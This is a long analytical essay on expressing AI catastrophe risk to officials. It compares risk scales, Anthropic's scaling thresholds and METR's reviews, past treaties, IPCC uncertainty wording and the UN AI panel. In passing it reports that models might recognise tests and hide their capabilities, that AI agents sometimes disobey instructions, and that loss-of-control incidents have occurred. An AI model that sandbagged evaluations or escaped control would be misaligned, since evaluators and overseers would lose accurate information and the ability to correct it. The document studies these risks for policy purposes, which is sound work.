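*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) ranks all the main threats to human survival on one colour-coded scale. It matches each colour to a level of action, using a classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction within 100 years | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
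| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor incentives and programmes | An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | A supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Efforts as large as the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing and sweeping state control | Loss of control over AI |
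| Purple | Imminent | An economy on a war footing | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962, but larger |

Most of the bands span a factor of 100 because Turchin and Denkenberger think nobody can estimate these risks more precisely. Each kind of event gets one colour, so all asteroids share a rating.

Suppose an official wants to rate the threat that a superintelligent AI with harmful goals kills everyone. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both estimates are rated orange, so the official can ignore the eightfold disagreement. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' 0.12% is barely orange and the concerned group's 20% is red.

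The colour is less stable if the official starts from the probability of a smaller disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that any catastrophe that kills about a billion people has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. The LEAP experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe on roughly that scale by 2100. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, which is yellow. But the tournament's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, which would give 1.25%, or orange. The choice between a carbon tax and a Manhattan Project would then depend on a guess about how likely such a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

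Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red. Their more detailed chart, however, gives AI that isn't aligned with human goals a 1% to 10% chance of destroying all life on Earth, which is orange by probability alone. They let experts raise a risk's colour for severity or urgency, and they worry that such an AI could spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from arising. But they deliberately set few rules for these adjustments, so another group could start with the same probability and leave AI at orange.

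They defend the wide bands by arguing that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability. They say an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting calls for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. But on their own scale, 5% is orange and 25% is red, and they prescribe very different actions for the two colors.

Turchin and Denkenberger think the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown. In a post about the paper, they propose that a group of experts choose the colour according to how much prevention is needed. This makes the scale circular for an official who wants to know how much prevention is needed. Experts could still use it to clearly announce a judgement they had reached on other grounds.

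### An index that starts at 9 for extinction

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a 0-to-10 index for AI threats on the blogging site Science 2.0, after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He sorts threats into five bands of likelihood and three of severity. A threat with limited effects scores 0 to 4, and one that could seriously disrupt society scores 4 to 8. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01%, and 9 if the probability is lower.

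The same superintelligent AI therefore scores 10 on the tournament's estimates for 2100, whether the official believes the experts or the superforecasters. Dorigo's shortest time frame is ten years. In 2022, the typical superforecaster gave only a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, which scores 9, and a 50% chance would raise the score by just one point.

The index depends most on the guess about severity. Dorigo considers AI-powered weapons unlikely to cause disaster in the short term and describes their severity as medium to high. At a low likelihood, medium severity would give a score of about 5 and high severity a score of 10. The scoring rule also conflicts with Dorigo's stated aim of directing attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity, because it ranks a nearly impossible extinction above a nearly certain social upheaval. The Torino scale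 avoids this by rating even a very large asteroid 0 if its chance of hitting is small enough.

Dorigo calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and says nobody should use the scores to allocate resources. The scores are meant to start an argument about the individual ratings. Dorigo notes that the Torino scale has a much clearer use in deciding which asteroids deserve more telescope time.

News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that in 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million for a runaway reaction. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's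 A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark himself puts the danger from advanced AI at 90%.

### Thresholds without a probability

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. One is for AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another is for AI that could replace the few specialists able to design a new one with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two cover AI with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, and AI that automates research.

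None of these thresholds refers to the probability of a catastrophe. When Anthropic judges how likely harm is, it uses words instead of numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed. An official can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 5% or one in a million.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was closer to the Torino scale because each level had a required response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels with matching safeguards and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers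 pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the retreat from hard commitments to upset some people but pointed out that the company had always been free to revise them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar approach. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, based mainly on their models' capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. They also agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Astronomers all use the same Torino chart, but each company writes its own tiers, so the same model could rate differently under two companies' frameworks.

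### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a numerical test. The company considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, their combined effect grew ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

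In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking they had not.

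METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their main estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the published results and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

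Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The company said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

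Acting on expectations makes sense here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them may recognise the acceleration too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that this had already happened to it. Astronomers use expectations too. NASA officials expected the 2024 YR4 warning about two weeks ahead, but it went out only after the calculated probability had passed 1%. By contrast, Anthropic's expectation was enough to meet its threshold. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

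The declaration also had few immediate consequences. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models for harmful tendencies, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It says it is still evaluating the implications. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a model at this threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one.

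An official could easily mistake "threshold met" for a warning of imminent catastrophe. METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low catastrophic risk. WHO's phase 6 caused the same confusion in 2009, because many people thought it measured how deadly the virus was rather than how far it had spread.

The main schemes differ in who assigns a level and in what it leads to:

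| Scheme | What it rates | Who assigns the level | Who can check it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | Chance and energy of one object's impact | Astronomers at several centres | Anyone with the observations | Published advice for each level |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Chance of extinction from one kind of event, with adjustments | A group of experts | Nobody, if the probability is unknown | A recommended scale of effort |
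| Dorigo's index | Likelihood and severity of one AI threat | Whoever fills in the table | Nobody, since the inputs are arbitrary | Discussion |
| Compton constant | Chance of losing control | The developer | Depends on what the developer publishes | Political pressure, Tegmark hopes |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Capabilities, or the pace of progress | The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Reviewers chosen by the company | Planned safeguards and reports |
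| EU risk tiers | Mainly capabilities | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The developer must make the risk acceptable before proceeding |

### What AI evaluators could borrow from astronomers

Independent checking would be the easiest feature of asteroid tracking to copy. JPL, ESA and NEODyS don't need anyone's permission to calculate an orbit or publish a different answer. Outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, can already test AI models that companies have released, but they need permission to study unreleased models and internal data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the company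 redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Governments could require developers to give several evaluators the same access and let them publish their conclusions without approval. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide, in the long run, whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Full publication would be harder to justify. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, and evidence about how AI accelerates research could well do that, whereas publishing an asteroid's orbit doesn't make an impact more likely. As a compromise, several teams could see everything but publish only their ratings and the reasons they can safely give. The public would then have to trust the evaluators more than it has to trust astronomers.

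Astronomers also rate one object at a time. Evaluators can rate a particular version of a model, and companies already publish safety documents for individual models. But an asteroid stays the same while astronomers study it, whereas a model's abilities can change when someone gives it new tools or trains it further. The harm a model could do also depends on its safeguards and on who uses it. The threshold that Anthropic met in November concerned its whole research programme, so a rating of a single model could not have replaced it.

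The hardest feature to reproduce is evidence that settles the question. More observations of an asteroid nearly always show that it will miss, and the Torino level returns to 0. An AI test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but if the model fails the test, that is weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may have used it badly. The model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do, a possibility that Anthropic's policy acknowledges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are also becoming harder to measure. Even a perfect measurement of a model's capabilities would not show whether a catastrophe will happen.

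A rating could fall if a developer improved its safeguards, but it would probably rise again as new models became more capable. Officials would therefore seldom get the all-clear that ends an asteroid alarm. If the rating stayed high for several years without a disaster, they might stop paying attention to it.

A scale is more likely to work if it covers one narrow danger. Several teams could measure how much the same version of a model helps novices with the laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. Governments could agree in advance which safeguards each result would require. The Active Site trial used a suitable design, but it took eight weeks, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones it tested. Evaluators would need faster trials, or developers would have to delay each model's release until its trial ended.

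## Do governments need an agreed number before they act together?

A government can set thresholds for AI on its own, but many responses to a global danger work only if several governments act together. The claim that they must first agree on a number can mean that they can't cooperate without one, that they will cooperate once they have one, or only that a number makes cooperation easier. One treaty concluded without an agreed estimate is enough to disprove the first version, and the second is false if governments have ignored a good estimate.

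The answer may also depend on what governments have to do. Paying scientists to study a danger together costs little. Warning systems usually cost more, and countermeasures even more. Binding limits are the hardest, because each government has to stop its own companies or armed forces from doing something they want to do.

### Ozone: a treaty signed while the estimates were moving

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences made four estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued. The first was about 7%, with a range from 2% to 20%, and the second, in 1979,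 was 16.5%. The estimate fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists remeasured the reactions and improved their models.

In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The academy's highest estimate, eight years earlier, had not led to a treaty, and its latest estimate was its lowest. An international assessment in 1986 put the ozone loss at about 9%, so negotiators still had figures that differed by a factor of two or more. They reached the 50% cut by bargaining, not from any of these estimates. American negotiators had proposed cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a freeze.

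The ozone hole is the obvious rival explanation. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted. The discovery must have made delay look riskier. But scientists had not yet established the cause when governments signed, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the talks. Within months of the signing, scientists proved that CFCs were responsible, and in 1990 governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

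Numbers did help inside the American government. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided, and its costs at $21 billion. Even benefits a hundred times smaller would have exceeded the costs, so officials didn't need to know whether the ozone loss would be 3% or 16%.

The ozone case differs from AI in ways that weaken it as a precedent. The academy's estimates varied in size, but all were of ozone loss, and chemists could test the mechanism in a laboratory. Manufacturers also expected to find substitutes. AI experts disagree about whether the mechanism of catastrophe is even plausible, and the companies that would have to stop building advanced AI have no substitute for it.

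### Climate: a stable range and unstable commitments

In climate science, by contrast, the main estimate hardly changed for decades. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a US academy panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research, gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990 and 2013, though it briefly raised the lower end to 2°C in between. It did not narrow the range substantially until 2021, when it gave 2.5 to 4°C.

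More than 150 governments signed the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, when the upper estimate of warming was three times the lower one. They promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They also agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures. But the convention mostly committed them to reporting their emissions and cooperating on research. Rich countries accepted only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

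Binding limits on emissions were much harder to agree on, and scientific uncertainty was only part of the reason. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not developing ones. Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol that December, with binding cuts for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. A more precise estimate of climate sensitivity would not have resolved either of the Senate's objections.

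In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government still chose its own cuts, and together the pledges fell well short of the goal. The agreed number gave critics a useful standard for judging the pledges, but it didn't make any government pledge more.

### How the IPCC words its uncertainty

Climate scientists also had to stop readers from interpreting the same words differently. The IPCC's authors use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, which in its present form dates from 2010:

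| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Authors report confidence separately from probability. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Unless they state otherwise, a probability term implies at least high confidence. When the evidence is too weak to support that, they can report "low confidence" and give no probability.

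The system lets readers see how the IPCC's opinion has changed. In 2001 the IPCC said it was "likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming. It changed this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013. The system also clarifies what a range means, even when its endpoints stay the same. Charney's panel attached no percentage to its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but in 2013 the IPCC gave at least a 66% chance that the true value lay within that range.

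Readers don't always follow the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the IPCC's sentences gave probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even with the table available. Their estimates were closer to the intended ones when the percentages appeared next to the words. The scale is also coarse for rare disasters, since its lowest band covers both one in 101 and one in a billion. An official weighing an extinction risk would need to distinguish between those.

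### Weapons treaties and the numbers they used

American and Soviet officials never agreed on the odds of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even, but nobody negotiated over that figure. Within a year of the crisis, the two governments had set up a hotline and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

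A dispute over a number helped prevent a wider ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground tests. The Soviet Union offered no more than three, and the treaty did not ban underground tests. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, which each side could count by satellite. Negotiators had to agree on how much each side could keep and how the other could check it, and a probability of war would not have settled either question.

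The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains even fewer numbers. It bans its members from developing or stockpiling any biological weapons, but they did not agree on the chance of a biological attack or on routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, and negotiations collapsed. The convention's weakness is a warning for anyone who wants an AI treaty, but agreeing on the probability of an attack would not have exposed the Soviet laboratories.

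### A precise number that the regulator disowned

American officials once had a precise estimate of the odds of a nuclear reactor meltdown, but later could no longer rely on it. It came from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, which was led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. The study used event trees, which follow each sequence of failures that could follow a first fault, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. It combined failure rates for pumps, valves and operators along the branches, and estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 years of operation for each reactor. With 100 reactors, that is one every 200 years.

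Most meltdowns considered in the study would have harmed few people. According to its summary, with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found the study's methods sound but its margins of error greatly understated. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the summary described the study poorly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable in January 1979, ten weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

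An official could have named the event, the method and the source of WASH-1400's figures, but could not have defended the range. The method stayed in use because the study had correctly identified small leaks and operator errors as major causes of meltdowns, and both later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators now use such calculations routinely, mostly to find the weakest parts of a plant, which is easier to defend than giving a single figure for the plant's overall risk.

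The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires them to report any accident whose radiation could matter to another country. The convention does not set a probability threshold for reporting.

### Which figures governments had agreed on

The cases look like this when sorted by the kind of action:

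| Action | Agreement | Figures in it | Agreed odds of disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared study | IPCC, 1988 | None | No |
| Warning | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | None | No |
| Warning | Asteroid thresholds, 2017 | 1% and 10% chance of impact | Yes, for each object |
| Money | Ozone fund, 1990 | $160 million to $240 million over three years | No |
| Money | Influenza pledges, 2006 | $1.9 billion | No |
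| Binding limits | Missile-defence treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors each | No |
| Binding limits | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None, because the ban is total | No |
| Binding limits | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 50% cut in CFCs | No |

Governments have taken all four kinds of action without an agreed probability, so none of them requires one. The asteroid thresholds are the exception because they apply before anything has happened, when a space agency needs to know which of many possible impacts deserve a warning, whereas a country reporting a reactor accident only has to notice that one has occurred.

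The table is biased, though, because it includes only agreements that governments reached. They may have dropped other proposals because nobody could say how large the danger was, and those would have left much less of a record. The cases show that governments can cooperate without an agreed number, but not how often the lack of one stops them.

### How governments have described AI risk

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but gave no figure for it. They mainly agreed to study the risks together. The governments at the summit also started the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

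The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control highly contentious, and warned that expert opinion can offer guidance but can't replace research. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted that passage as a reason to develop better methods of assessing the risk.

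The *2026 International AI Safety Report* tells policymakers to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

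According to the same edition, experts can't simply replace the missing probability with a danger threshold, because they find it difficult to judge how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory safeguards are justified. Even with an agreed threshold, several capabilities might combine in ways nobody understands, so evaluators could miss the moment when a model crossed it. The edition calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

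The United Nations set up its own body in 2025, with 40 members from all regions and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as its first co-chairs. In its preliminary report of July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability for them. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and it reported growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

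The panel cited estimates of AI's economic effect ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output in a scenario of full automation. It also quoted the median from a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters. So the panel had no general objection to experts' forecasts or to publishing wide ranges, and it could have treated catastrophe the same way. A fair reason for the difference is that economists have measured productivity for decades and can correct their forecasts as data arrive.

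In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident that summer at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the present evidence for loss-of-control scenarios as weak and attributes this to the immaturity of AI testing, but like the panel, it explicitly does not conclude that the risk is low.

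Missing evidence doesn't show that the danger from AI is small, though officials often assume it does. A smoke detector with no battery stays silent whether or not the house is on fire. But missing evidence doesn't show that the danger is large either, and it leaves an official who has to rank AI against other risks with no estimate to use.

The two bodies also define loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel's brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which can include a failure that lasts only a few hours. If each body published a probability, the UN panel's could be much higher even if the two agreed about the risks, so governments would have to settle on a definition before they could agree on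 a number.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and some of its leading scientists have gone further. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper, published in *Science*, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it weakens the claim that only Western researchers take the danger seriously.

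### Would governments trust a number from the UN panel?

A shared number needs a source that governments accept, and some already dispute the standing of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and told the organisation not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Better evidence about the probability of catastrophe would not answer this objection, because it concerns who does the assessing.

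Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them. The founding resolution had left those rules open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead.

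Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in the July report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. It criticised AI companies for testing their own products but relied heavily on evidence from those companies. Its mandate is to record disagreements, yet it presented a "broad consensus" with a note that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish competing views and use calibrated language about uncertainty. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so their criticism isn't hostile to the idea of one.

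Others have gone further. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design it, and traces this to Bengio's concern with existential risk. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Ahmed's allegation is serious because a company's backers could gain from either a high or low estimate of the risk. Published declarations of interest would let outsiders judge the allegation.

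United Nations University (2025) recommends that bodies like the IPCC stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while making their work directly useful for decisions. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the most serious threat to its independence. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. The UN's AI panel publishes its findings without UN review or approval, which gives its scientists more freedom. Governments would have less reason to feel bound by a probability from the panel, however, because they would not have agreed to it.

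The panel could adopt the IPCC's confidence language without waiting for a probability. On severe loss of control, it might report limited evidence, low agreement and therefore low confidence, and describe the competing positions. Officials would learn how firm the science is, and could see in the next annual report whether the ratings had changed.

### The best case for needing numbers

Governments have concluded treaties without agreeing on the odds of the danger, but they still have to divide the cost of acting together, and their estimates of the danger affect how much each is willing to pay.

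Suppose two countries would each lose $10 trillion in an AI catastrophe, and a joint safety programme costing $40 billion would halve the risk. Country A puts the probability at 1%, and Country B at 0.1%.

- The programme is worth 0.5 × 1% × $10 trillion = $50 billion to A.
- It is worth 0.5 × 0.1% × $10 trillion = $5 billion to B.
- If they split the cost equally, B pays $20 billion for a benefit of $5 billion, and refuses.
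- If A pays $36 billion and B pays $4 billion, both gain.

They can therefore cooperate without agreeing on the probability, as long as their separate benefits add up to more than the cost. But this gives B a motive to understate the risk. If B secretly shares A's estimate of 1%, it saves $16 billion by claiming to believe 0.1%. With many countries, each can play down the risk and hope that others will pay. The best argument for an estimate from a trusted outside body is that it would make such claims harder to sustain.

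A computer model helped European governments negotiate over acid rain. In 1985 many of them agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by a flat 30%, a round number that didn't account for where the sulphur fell, and Britain refused to sign. For the next treaty, in 1994, negotiators used a model from an institute in Austria. It traced sulphur from each country to where it landed and compared the amounts with what the soils and lakes there could absorb. Countries then accepted different cuts, and Britain agreed to 80% by 2010. Britain was also replacing coal with gas by then, so the model was not the only reason it agreed. The model also dealt with damage that scientists could measure, whereas AI forecasters have no such measurements of a catastrophe.

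Numbers are also useful for setting thresholds. If a rule applies only above a certain level of danger, governments need a way to tell when that level has been reached. They can avoid probabilities by choosing something they can count, as they did with interceptors and tonnes of CFCs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Inspectors could check a limit like that, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit becomes a worse measure of danger over time.

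Countable limits also leave open how strict the rule should be, and the people who lose by it are entitled to ask. CFC makers could expect to sell substitutes, and developing countries received money to switch. An AI company that had to stop training larger models might lose its main business, and a poor country might lose cheaper medical care or teaching. A government that tells them only that catastrophe can't be ruled out could defend almost any restriction the same way. It would need to give at least a lower bound on the probability, with reasons that those affected could examine and dispute.

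Governments therefore need an agreed number more when an action costs more, and less when its benefits exceed its costs by a wider margin. They can defend cheap, reversible steps on the present evidence, such as joint research and a duty to report serious AI incidents across borders. A worldwide limit on training would cost some countries and companies far more than others, and those facing the highest costs would have good reason to contest an estimate offered with low confidence.

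## Did the divergent estimates hurt or help the case for acting on AI risk?

Governments have often acted together without agreeing on the odds of a disaster, but experts have rarely disagreed in public as widely as they have about AI catastrophe, with estimates from 0% to 99%. One view is that these figures won AI risk attention that words alone would not have. Another is that their spread discredited the warnings and gave opponents of regulation a reason to wait. The figures may also have made little difference, because politicians were reacting to other things.

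The effect of the divergent estimates is hard to judge from the public record, because each figure came from a particular person at a particular moment, and both may have affected how people responded. Experimenters can change the figure and keep everything else the same, but so far they have mostly done this with topics other than AI catastrophe.

### Do numbers make officials bolder?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people are strongly biased towards treating a risk stated as a number as better founded than one stated in words, even when the number is a guess. If so, a p(doom) estimate could lead officials to take action that the evidence doesn't support.

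*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested a closely related idea. The researchers gave 208 officials at the US National War College three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some officials, chosen at random, read the chances in words, and the others read them as percentages. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in a certain compound, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive. The officials rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials on a second course read only this version of the rescue, and 1,458 members of the public took the full survey online.

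Percentages did not increase support for acting in any of these groups. Support fell by 0.45 points among the public. In the second group of officials it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of officials, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.2. These results are decent evidence that percentages don't make officials more willing to act, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's summary that percentages make them more cautious.

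One possible reason for the caution is that readers can multiply percentages. A 65% chance of finding the hostages and an 80% chance of then saving them give a 52% chance of success, which sounds less promising than "likely" followed by "very likely."

The result applies only partly to AI. Each official saw one estimate per question, and the chances in the rescue scenario were far larger than most estimates of AI catastrophe. The cautious choice is also unclear for AI. In the experiment, it was to leave the soldiers at home, but a cautious official who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might restrict AI companies or refuse to restrict them until somebody knows more.

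Friedman and colleagues also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, mostly about checkable facts such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave too many answers near 0% or 100%. The gap was not statistically significant among the better half of the officials. Friedman's later study of 1,894 officials suggests that brief training helps. These results are a reason to trust a p(doom) of 0% or 99% less than the figures in between.

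### When the experts visibly disagree

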